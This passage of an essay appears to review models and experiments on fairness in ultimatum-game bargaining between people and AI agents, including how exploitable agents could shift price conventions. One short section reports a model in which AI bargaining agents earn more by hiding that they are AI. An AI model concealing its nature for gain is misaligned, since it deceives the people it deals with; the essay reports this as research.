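Mistakes can speed up the drift. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they may keep retaliating against each other. Unconditional cooperators avoid this, and *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* shows that they can therefore easily invade a population of 100 tit-for-tat players. In a market, sellers might similarly mistake fair offers for unfair ones. If fair refusers turn down 5% of $150 offers by mistake, they earn an average of $47.50 per meeting while yielding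 agents earn $50. Yielding then spreads because it earns more, even if every buyer is fair.

García and van Veelen report that even if players in the prisoner's dilemma can use any strategy, every equilibrium is open to some indirect invasion, so populations should move back and forth between cooperation and defection. They think the strategies that random changes introduce matter more than how clever the players are. García and Traulsen add that a model's results can change considerably with the strategies its designer includes, and that including only tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection overestimates how much cooperation will evolve. The same caution applies to Dawid and Dermietzel's model, which has only one responsive strategy and no agent that yields to some unfair demands but not others.

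### What to monitor

Sales records are a poor guide to how many agents would yield. Suppose 20 buyers in 10,000 offer $110, each to a different seller. About two of those offers lead to a sale if 10% of sellers are exploitable, and about ten do if 50% are. In both cases, well over 99% of sales take place at $150. Records that included refused offers would show what fraction of the 20 succeeded, but 20 offers are too few to estimate the share of exploitable sellers precisely.

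Anyone who wants to know whether the convention is at risk therefore has to test sellers regularly with unfair offers. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who accept, each round of tests needs about 300 sellers. Copies of one AI agent with the same instructions tend to respond alike, so it makes sense to test each common product and setup separately, then weight the results by how many deals it handles. A new version needs a new test even if prices haven't changed.

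Testing newly installed agents separately also helps. If 20% of all agents yield but 60% of new ones do, the overall share is likely to rise. The tests should include offers such as $145 as well as $110, because small over-demands give owners the strongest reason to replace an agent that refuses.

A website could also use these tests to reward refusal. Suppose it sometimes sends a seller a test offer of $110, completes the purchase if the seller accepts, and pays the seller $50 if they refuse. Refusing earns $40 more than accepting when the offer is a test, and $10 less when it is real. If 1% of offers are real offers of $110 and sellers can't tell them from tests, fair refusers would earn more on average than sellers who accept once tests made up more than 0.25% of offers.

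## Modelling people who learn alongside fixed AI agents

When sellers in a fair market copy each other at random, yielding is as likely to become rarer as to spread. Adding AI agents that always yield makes people more likely to yield over time, because people can copy the agents but they never copy people. Models of mixed populations differ in their assumptions about this effect, and some leave it out.

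### How strongly payoffs guide copying

Anyone building such a model has to decide who bargains with whom, who copies whom, which agents never change, and how closely people follow payoffs. Most recent models treat the last of these in the same way. A randomly chosen person looks at a randomly chosen role model and copies them with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−β*g*)),

where *g* is how much more the role model earns and β is the strength of selection. (In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the exploitable share.) The table shows the chance of copying for a pie of 1.

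| β | Role model earns the same | Role model earns 0.1 more | Role model earns 0.4 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50.2% | 51% |
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 73% | 98% |
| 100 | 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The strength of selection, β, can reverse a model's conclusions. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) simulated people playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma among AI agents that either always cooperated or cooperated only with people who also cooperated. When selection was weak, the unconditional cooperators did more to spread cooperation, because people often copied them even though cooperating gave a lower payoff. The selective agents did more when selection was strong, because they raised the payoff from cooperating.

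In their equation for very large populations, if cooperating costs 1, unconditional AI cooperators can bring everyone to cooperate once they make up more than 1 − *e*^(−β) of the population. This threshold rises with β, from about 10% when β is 0.1 to 63% when β is 1.

### Strict receivers and generous proposers

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, by Zhao Song and colleagues, applies the same copying rule to the ultimatum game. The model has 100 people who only propose and 100 who only receive, like buyers and sellers. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1, which in the bicycle market means $150 or $110. Strict receivers refuse 0.1, and lenient ones accept it. Lenient receivers are therefore exploitable, and *e* is their share of all receivers, including AI agents.

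As before, a low offer earns the proposer 0.9*e* on average, compared with 0.5 for a fair one. If a share *x* of proposers make low offers, lenient receivers earn 0.1*x* more than strict ones.

People copy only those in their own role, who may be people or AI agents. Song and colleagues added AI proposers that always offer 0.5 or AI receivers that always refuse offers of 0.1. They calculated what share of the time each group of people would be fair in the long run, assuming that people very rarely switch strategy at random.

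Strict receivers worked much better than generous proposers. When selection was weak (β = 0.1), a single strict receiver was enough to make both groups of people fair almost all the time. When it was strong (β = 100), it took about 58. Generous proposers could at best get other proposers to make fair offers, and they achieved nothing when selection was strong.

Generous AI proposers offer every receiver 0.5, so they give receivers no reason to be strict. Strict AI receivers make low offers less profitable and give people a strict example to copy. Song and colleagues report that a combination of 20 strict receivers and 38 generous proposers did as well as 58 strict receivers.

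The published threshold of 58 strict AI receivers may come from the software and not from the model. If all 100 human receivers are lenient, low offers earn more than fair ones until there are 80 strict AI receivers. Fairness can dominate the long-run average slightly earlier, because fair populations also tend to stay fair, but recalculating from the paper's formulas gives a threshold of 76. Standard computer arithmetic can hold numbers up to roughly 10^308. The calculation exceeds that limit with 57 strict receivers and just fits within it with 58.

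Even 76 strict receivers wouldn't make an unfair population fair any time soon, because the chance that a single fair proposer's strategy would spread to all the others is about 1 in 10^49. These long-run averages compare how hard it is to leave each state, and at high values of β they don't show what would happen within a human lifetime.

Song and colleagues also tried a discriminating AI proposer, which knows what each receiver will accept. It offers 0.5 to strict receivers and 0.1 to lenient ones, so people now earn less by being lenient. They report that about eight of these proposers were enough when β was 100. The same recalculation gives 13, still far fewer than 76.

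This proposer acts like a buyer who can always tell which sellers are exploitable. People can escape its low offers by becoming strict, but a lenient AI agent with fixed instructions can't.

Song and colleagues checked their results by varying the offers, the strength of selection and the number of AI agents. Both groups of people were fair nearly all the time in about 88% of the settings with strict receivers and generous proposers, compared with about 50% of those with discriminating proposers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the settings behind the 88% figure had large numbers of AI agents in both roles.

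### Replacing the strict AI agents with lenient ones

We can adapt this model to study exploitable agents, though the calculations below are not results from the paper. Suppose *M* lenient AI receivers join *N* human receivers who all start out strict, and every proposer offers 0.5. Strict and lenient receivers then earn the same, so a human who looks at a role model of the other type copies them half the time.

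Let *k* be the number of strict people. In each update, one person looks at one role model. The chance that a strict person becomes lenient is

(*k*/*N*) × (*N* − *k* + *M*)/(*N* + *M*) × 1/2,

because both lenient people and AI agents can serve as examples. The chance that a lenient person becomes strict is

((*N* − *k*)/*N*) × *k*/(*N* + *M*) × 1/2.

The two differ only because of the AI agents. Subtracting one from the other shows that the number of strict people shrinks, on average, by a fraction *M*/(2*N*(*N* + *M*)) per update.

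With 5 AI agents and 100 people, this is about 0.024% per update, or 2.4% after an average of one update per person. The number of strict people halves after about 29 updates per person. Low offers become more profitable than fair ones once more than 5/9 (56%) of all receivers are lenient, the same threshold as before.

| Lenient AI agents among 100 people | Updates per person until half the people are lenient | Updates per person until low offers pay |
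|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 162 |
| 5 | 29 | 32 |
| 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 50 | 4 | 2 |

If sellers reconsidered their bargaining strategy every month, five lenient agents would take less than three years to make $110 offers worthwhile. Once buyers started making them, leniency would spread faster.

The AI agents speed up a shift to unfairness that could happen without them. In Song and colleagues' model, a population with no AI agents spends practically all its time in the unfair state if β is 1 or more. But while all offers are fair, one lenient person among 100 strict people has only a 1% chance of eventually being copied by everyone. Five lenient AI agents raise that chance to about 80%. If leniency dies out among people anyway, it can return when someone copies an AI agent.

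Markets will probably contain strict AI agents too. If *L* AI agents are lenient and *S* are strict, the share of lenient people tends on average towards *L*/(*L* + *S*), the lenient share among the AI agents. This happens however few AI agents there are, but it takes longer when there are fewer.

In the earlier market, 20% of sellers are AI agents and 70% of those are exploitable, so only 14% of all sellers are exploitable at first. The exploitable share of people would gradually rise towards 70%, and low offers would become profitable after about 14 updates per person. If only half of the AI agents were exploitable, the overall share would level off at 50%. That is just too low to make low offers profitable for a buyer who can make only one offer, but more than enough for a buyer who can easily try other sellers.

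Discriminating proposers would slow the spread of leniency because they reduce the payoff from being lenient. With five lenient AI receivers and β at 10, adding three discriminating proposers to 100 fair ones would be enough to hold the lenient share at about 43%. With β at 1, three would be far too few, because people would barely respond to the lower payoff.

### What exactly people copy

The calculation fails if people copy only other people. Lenient AI agents then no longer lead people to become more lenient, and the mix of strict and lenient people changes only by chance. The AI agents still make low offers more profitable, but five of them among 105 receivers add less than 0.05 to a low offer's average payoff.

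Booker and colleagues use a separate β for AI role models, so people can treat them differently from human ones. That wouldn't protect a fair convention in the reversed model, because when strict and lenient receivers earn the same, the chance of copying is 50% for any β. To represent reluctance, a model needs a separate probability that people will consider copying an AI agent. If they consider it a tenth as often as copying a person, the times in the table become about ten times as long for a given number of AI agents.

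The model also assumes that sellers can copy each other's willingness to accept low offers. It is unclear how human sellers could do this when every offer is $150, because nobody can see who would accept $110. The assumption makes more sense for owners of AI agents, who can adopt someone else's product or instructions without knowing how the agent will respond to a low offer.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models that kind of copying. Its 512 simulated users choose and instruct AI assistants that play cooperation games for them, and they tend to imitate users whose assistants did better, with β set to 1. A user who changes settings gets a new strategy generated with those settings, not an exact copy of the other user's strategy. In a bargaining version, a user who copied the settings of a popular seller agent might get an agent that is stricter or more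 lenient than the original.

People may also behave differently when they know they are dealing with an AI agent. *The art of compensation*, a study of mixed teams of people and AI agents, cites a review of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly towards computer players and tried to exploit them. In Song and colleagues' model, human proposers make the same offer to everyone, so it can't represent someone who offers $150 to people and $110 to machines.

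### Influence without copying

AI agents can change people's behaviour through payoffs alone. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models 100 people who play both roles in the ultimatum game and copy only each other. About 10% of their interactions are with AI agents designed to make them fairer.

The AI agents accepted higher offers more often, with an even chance of accepting an offer of 0.25. When they made offers themselves, they estimated the least that the other person would accept and offered that, so stricter people got more. Cimpeanu and Stewart found three possible outcomes:

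- People become as fair as the AI agents' rules encourage them to be.
- People offer almost nothing and accept almost anything, as they would without the AI agents.
- People make offers that satisfy the AI agents but demand so much themselves that they refuse each other's offers.

Which of the three outcomes occurs depends on how generous and how strict people are at the start. Cimpeanu and Stewart ran the model 20 times from each of about 10,000 starting points, and all three outcomes were common.

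The first outcome is possible only if the AI agents' acceptance rises steeply enough. Someone who offers slightly more gives up money in every deal with another person, who would have accepted the old offer. Extra deals in the 10% of meetings that are with AI agents have to make up for this loss. Under Cimpeanu and Stewart's formula, an AI agent's chance of accepting has to rise by almost 13 percentage points for each extra 1% of the pie near an offer of 0.25. On their acceptance curve, that would mean a rise from 10% to 90% as offers increase from about 0.21 to 0.29.

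A successful outcome can also be far from an equal split. When an offer of 0.25 has an even chance of acceptance, the formula gives a final offer of only 0.25 to 0.27.

In the third outcome, which is worse than ordinary unfairness, people offer around 0.3 but refuse anything below 0.5. They can therefore deal only with AI agents, and about 90% of meetings produce nothing. A small change by one person doesn't help, because other people still refuse an offer of 0.31. Only meetings with AI agents affect anyone's earnings, and people earn more in them by staying strict. This outcome disappeared when Cimpeanu and Stewart raised the offer with an even chance of acceptance to 0.5.

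A designer who uses AI agents to protect an equal split should therefore test what happens when people deal with each other. An agent could get everyone to treat it fairly while deals between people collapse.

Cimpeanu and Stewart also asked whether such agents gain by hiding what they are. In their model, an agent's earnings rise or fall in proportion to how often it reveals itself, so it does best by either always or never revealing itself. It can earn more by revealing itself if this helps it judge what people will accept and people don't react too strongly. If they respond with much lower offers, it earns more by hiding.

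They then studied a repeated game in which players can pay a cost to help each other. Hiding usually made it easier to find a strategy that encouraged people to cooperate, but such strategies could still be rare. When help was worth 1.5 times its cost and people insisted on 40% of the total gain, only about 0.01% of strategies gave them at least that share.

### When a group decides

A buyer may also need a group to approve a price, such as a committee of people and AI agents. *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) studies an ultimatum game in which one person makes an offer to a group. If enough members accept, they share the offered amount equally.

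They asked 400 people online what they would offer and the least they would accept, with 100 people in each of four versions.

| Group, including the proposer | Acceptances needed | Average offer to the whole group | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.279 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.328 | 0.218 |
| 10 | 1 of 9 | 0.265 | 0.202 |
| 10 | 9 of 9 | 0.354 | 0.234 |

People offered more when everyone had to agree. They also demanded more, though in groups of ten the difference in demands could be due to chance. The offers were still far from equal, since an offer of 0.354 gives nine responders about 0.04 each and leaves the proposer with 0.646.

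Santos and colleagues also built a model of 100 agents who bargained in groups of ten, where half of the group had to accept an offer for it to succeed. Without AI agents, nearly everyone made and accepted low offers. When 10 of the 100 agents had fixed instructions to make high offers and refuse low ones, more than 80% of the population did the same in the long run. The fixed agents gave others an example to copy and made low offers more likely to fail. The results were similar for β of 0.5, 1 and 2, a much narrower range than Song and colleagues tested.

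The decision rule matters just as much when the fixed agents are exploitable. Suppose a proposer facing nine responders can keep either 0.5 with certainty or 0.9 if enough of them accept. Only exploitable responders accept the unfair offer. The table shows the share of exploitable agents above which the unfair offer earns more on average in randomly chosen groups.

| Acceptances needed | Exploitable share needed |
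|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 9% |
| 5 of 9 | 52% |
| 9 of 9 | 94% |

If one acceptance is enough, a group with a single exploitable member will approve any offer. Requiring a majority brings the threshold close to the one for a single seller, and requiring unanimity protects the group even if most of its members are exploitable. But unanimity also lets a single member block a fair offer by wrongly refusing it.

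### Checking a simulation

The update rule deserves the closest look. García and Traulsen argue that a mechanism that makes cooperation advantageous should work regardless of how agents learn, but the spread of leniency in the reversed model depends on people copying strategies that earn no more than their own. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), agents learn the ultimatum game by trial and error, without copying anyone, and give weight to fairness as well as money. If receivers learned only from their own results, lenient AI agents couldn't make them lenient while all offers were fair.

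Results can also depend on the copying rule. Roca (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, notes that placing players on a grid greatly helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if they always copy their most successful neighbour, but helps much less if copying involves chance. Alexander and Skyrms's equal split on a grid was less sensitive to the rule, since it survived a change to a gentler one.

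The average change predicts a single run more reliably in a larger population. In the reversed model with 100 people and five AI agents, when half the people are strict, the AI agents reduce the number of strict people by about 1.2 per round of updates. Chance typically moves it by about 5 in either direction, so a single run could go either way. With 10,000 people and 500 AI agents, the AI agents reduce it by about 119 per round, while chance moves it by about 50. Relative to population size, random drift is slower in the larger population, but the AI agents' effect is about the same.

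A good simulation also includes runs with several shares and mixtures of fixed agents. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that most models treat AI agents as independent, when one company may control many of them. An update from that company could then turn all the lenient agents strict at once. The people who had copied them would still be lenient, and while offers stayed fair, it would take five strict agents another 29 updates per person to halve the number of lenient people.

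Finally, a simulation should include tests that could overturn its result. The table gives such tests for the case with 100 people, five lenient AI agents and offers that are all fair at first.

| Change to the reversed model | Updates per person until low offers pay |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| People consider copying AI agents half as readily | 64 |
| People consider copying AI agents a tenth as readily | 320 |
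| People never copy AI agents | No tendency towards leniency |
| Strict people refuse 5% of fair offers by mistake, with β = 10 | 14 |

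## Whether exposure changes what people demand and accept

In the models of drift and copying, people can change both what they ask for and what they refuse. Experiments have mostly tested these changes separately. Some measure whether people lower their standards after a series of bad offers. Others look at how much people demand from a machine, or whether a stubborn minority can change a group's habits.

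### Getting used to bad offers

*What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) tested whether people who are used to bad offers become more willing to accept them. In the main experiment, 150 people in Zurich, mostly students, played 15 rounds in one of two markets where proposers offered responders a share of 100 chips. In the first market, two proposers competed for each responder and offered 78 chips on average. In the second, two responders competed for each proposer's offer, which averaged 31 chips.

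Everyone then played 15 rounds of an ordinary ultimatum game with random partners. Before seeing each offer, responders named the lowest amount they would accept. In the first round, the average minimum was 49 chips among responders from the generous market and 36 among those from the stingy market.

Each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so a minimum of 49 chips was about 24% of the money and a minimum of 36 chips was about 16%. In the bicycle market, these minimums would be prices of $124 and $116. Both groups would have accepted much less than half the money, but a typical responder from the first market would reject a demand of 0.8, while one from the second would accept it.

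The difference averaged about 10 chips over the 15 rounds. According to a fitted trend, it shrank by 0.44 chips per round, which would leave about half of the initial difference in the last round.

Two more experiments, with 294 people, separated the offers people had seen from the money they had earned. In one, people switched roles between the two parts. In the other, everyone learned the average offers in both markets. People set their first minimum 2.6 chips higher when the average share they had seen offered was 10 percentage points higher, and 1.3 chips higher when the share they had earned was 10 points higher. Seeing other people's deals can therefore change a seller's standards even if the seller never gets a bad offer.

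These estimates imply that a small minority of exploitable agents would have little effect through exposure. If a tenth of the offers a seller sees and receives were for $110 instead of $150, the average share offered would fall by 4 percentage points, and the seller's lowest acceptable price would fall by only about $1. A website that featured its cheapest sales could lower that minimum further.

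### When someone else will accept

A rival who accepts bad offers can change people's behaviour much faster. In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) had 238 students play 20 rounds of an ultimatum game in several versions. In three versions, a proposer made a single offer to one, two or five responders. If several accepted, the computer picked one at random to get the money.

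| Responders per offer | Average accepted offer, last round | Range of most offers, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 40–50% (69% of offers) |
| Two | 19% | 15–25% (67% of offers) |
| Five | 14% | 5–15% (80% of offers) |

Low offers succeed more often with several responders because only one of them has to accept. But each responder also became less willing to refuse. A responder with one rival was 27 percentage points less likely to refuse than a lone responder facing the same offer, and a responder with four rivals was 53 points less likely.

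Fischbacher and colleagues attribute this change to what responders expected of each other. People who believed that all their rivals would refuse were about 37 percentage points more likely to refuse as well. Once the analysis accounted for these beliefs, the number of rivals made little difference. A responder who cares about fairness can punish a greedy proposer only if nobody else takes the offer. (The experimenters measured these beliefs but didn't assign them, so some people may have planned to refuse and then assumed that others would too.)

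Proposers adjusted their offers as the models assume. Offering half earned the most with one responder, while offering 5% earned the most with five. In each version, most offers were close to the most profitable one.

An exploitable agent is a rival seller who always accepts. If a buyer has sent the same $110 offer to such an agent, a seller who knows this also knows that refusing won't hurt the buyer. Asking several sellers at once also makes it easier to find an exploitable one. If all ordinary sellers refuse $110, offering it to one seller at a time is better for the buyer than offering $150 when more than 56% of sellers are exploitable. The threshold falls to 33% with two sellers at a time and 15% with five.

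### How people treat machines

People may also demand more from an AI agent because they feel less bad about taking advantage of it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. Some played a trust game. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player got nothing.

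The table shows how many second players chose the equal split after the first player had trusted them.

| Country | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The gap in Japan was small enough to be due to chance. Pessimism about machines can't explain the gap in the United States, because these players already knew that their partner had trusted them. Americans who took everything from an AI agent rated their guilt at an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

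The first player in this game can't refuse an unfair split, so the results show how people treat such an agent, not how much they would demand from one that could refuse.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied a game in which players could refuse offers. They analysed data from 2,234 people in the United States, who bargained in groups of three over 12 points per round. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision, and they didn't know how they were labelled to others.

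In mixed groups, AI-labeled players earned about £0.73 per round and human-labeled players £0.88, a difference of about 18%. AI-labeled players joined slightly fewer agreements, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. When human-labeled players faced one opponent of each kind, they initially proposed an average of 3.3 points for the human and 2.4 for the AI.

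The gap changed little over ten rounds with the same partners, although the players labeled as AI were people who could refuse. An AI agent that is honestly labeled could therefore get worse offers even if it insists on half. But these opening demands didn't always succeed. In agreements between two players, people kept 5.4 points with a partner labeled as AI and 5.3 with one labeled as human, a difference that could be due to chance.

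How people respond to an unfair demand from an AI agent is less clear. The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to accept 10 cents out of a dollar from an AI than from a human. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) links such choices to a belief that AI decides by reason and people by emotion. But in the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people accepted offers from AI about as often as offers from humans.

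### Bargaining through an AI agent

An AI agent that bargains for a person may be treated worse than the person would be. When Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players acted on behalf of humans, players with an AI label still earned £0.148 less per round. The gap was £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as independent. The difference between these gaps was too uncertain to show whether mentioning a human owner helps.

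In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, Petrova (2026) reports a similar pattern in other games. People showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when they weren't sure.

An agent can still be worth using if it bargains well enough to make up for this. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) uses the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues to compare AI advisers, coaches and delegates, and finds an advantage for delegates, which act without waiting for approval. It also notes that every trade between two players changes what the third can trade later. An agent that gives too much away could therefore affect people who never deal with it, even if nobody's idea of fairness changes.

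### From machines back to people

Someone who gets used to pushing AI agents around might start pushing people around too. The closest experiments address slightly different questions, and their results conflict.

In *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), participants first received an unfair allocation from either an AI or a human. In a second game, they could give up some of their own reward to punish another person who had behaved selfishly.

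| Experiment | People | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 12% | 19% |
| 2a and 2b | 922 | 74–78% | 84–88% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64% | 77% |

In the third experiment, the first game divided time and the second divided money, so the effect carried over between different kinds of decision. According to Zhang and colleagues, people blamed the AI less for treating them unfairly, and this made them less eager to punish unfairness afterwards.

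Everyone in this comparison had been treated unfairly, so the gap could mean that an unfair AI makes people more tolerant, that an unfair human makes them more vengeful, or both. Because the AI demanded more than a fair share, the experiments don't show what people learn from an agent that gives in.

An effect of this size would matter if it applied to refusals in bargaining. If people who normally refuse a demand of 0.9 half the time refused it a sixth less often, roughly the proportional drop in the third experiment, the average payoff from demanding 0.9 would rise from 0.45 to about 0.53. That demand would then yield more than asking for half, even if the population had no exploitable agents.

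Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no carry-over from a group game to a later two-person game. They put 236 people in groups of three with one computer player and had them contribute to a shared pot for ten rounds. The computer player, labelled either human or AI, gave everything, matched the group's average or gave nothing. Participants then played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed was another member of their group.

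Neither the computer's label nor its strategy detectably changed how often people cooperated in this last game. A player that always gives everything resembles an exploitable agent, so this result is some evidence against the idea that exploitation becomes a habit. But people saw only the group's total contributions, so they couldn't tell which player was giving everything. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because it had about 40 people for each combination of label and strategy.

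The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. I expect the effect of exposure on later bargaining to depend on whether people can see who conceded, as a buyer can when a seller accepts $110 for a bicycle.

### Learning to refuse more

Training an AI can also make people stricter about the offers they accept. In the 2023 experiment by Treiman and colleagues, 213 people responded to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told about half of them that their answers would train an AI they would meet later. This group refused offers of $3 or less more often than the other group did, but treated higher offers the same way. The difference was fairly small, at about 0.36 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test result. In a second experiment, people also refused more offers when only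 others would meet the AI.

Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents. People selling their own bicycles, with more money at stake, might be less willing to give up a sale to train a machine to be fair.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When participants who had trained an AI did the task again later, they still behaved as they had during training, even though the researchers had told them that their answers would no longer train anything. If buyers' agents really learn from sellers' answers, telling sellers this might make refusal more common and keep it common for a while.

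People can also learn from each other to refuse offers. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, participants responded to offers, learned how another person responded, and then responded to new offers. Learning about the other person's refusals changed their own. This supports the copying models' assumption that strictness can spread, at least where people can see refusals.

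### Why 25% is not the tipping point for bargaining

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), by Damon Centola and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on committed minorities. In ten online groups, 194 people played a naming game, in which two players each name the same picture and earn money if the names match. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on a different one. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about 25% of the group, but most people abandoned it when there were more.

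Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the game with language models. Committed minorities could change the models' conventions too, but the share needed ranged from a few percent to about two thirds, depending on the model and on which name the population had settled on. The name mattered because the models collectively favoured some names over others.

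The 25% figure doesn't apply to exploitable agents, because people in a naming game lose nothing by switching to a new name once others use it, whereas a seller who gives in to an over-demander gets a smaller share from then on. If some buyers insist on 0.9, a seller who can offer only one price does better by conceding once they make up more than 80% of buyers.

Unlike confederates who insist on a new name, exploitable agents give people who ask for half no immediate reason to change. Anyone who uses the old name with such a confederate loses a payment, but someone who asks for half still gets it from an agent that takes whatever is left.

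Exploitable agents change the convention only if someone tries a higher demand and finds that it earns more. If they make up 25% of the population, whether it does depends on how often everyone else accepts the demand. A demand of 0.9 earns 0.225 on average if the others always refuse it, but about 0.56 if they accept it half the time.

### An experiment on the whole chain

These experiments show that proposers demand more when responders refuse less, that a run of bad offers lowers the minimum people will accept, and that some people treat machines worse than they treat other people. None of them shows that success against exploitable agents makes people demand more from other people, or that a minority of such agents can shift a whole bargaining population.

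One experiment could test both by having populations of 20 people, half proposers and half responders, play an ultimatum game with a random partner in each round. After 20 rounds, the researchers would add computer responders that accept any offer, then remove them 20 rounds later. Proposers would know that some responders might be computers but not which ones. In every round, human responders would state the lowest offer they would accept, as in Herz and Taubinsky's experiment, so that changes in their standards would be visible even if nobody made a low offer.

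The table shows what proposers could expect to earn with different shares of computer responders, assuming people always accept a demand of 0.6 and accept a demand of 0.9 half the time.

| Computer share of responders | Demand of 0.5 | Demand of 0.6 | Demand of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With a 60% share of computers, large demands should spread even if human responders never change their minimums, so this condition would test whether proposers notice the opportunity. With a 20% share, a demand of 0.9 becomes the most profitable only if people start accepting it more than 58% of the time. If large demands spread in the 20% condition and people's stated minimums also fell, the exploitable minority would have changed how everyone else bargains. The last rounds, played without the computers, would test whether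 the old habit returns.

The experiment would need many populations, because people in the same population influence each other. In the ultimatum sessions of Fischbacher and colleagues, average accepted offers in six separate groups ranged from 38% to 48%. With that much variation, the experiment would need about ten populations per condition, or 600 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point shift would take about 3,600 people, roughly 60% more than Godazgar and colleagues analysed.

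A further condition could label the computer responders so that proposers know when they face one. Proposers would probably learn to offer the computers very little. If they then also offered people less than proposers did in a population that had never met the computers, the habit would have carried over.
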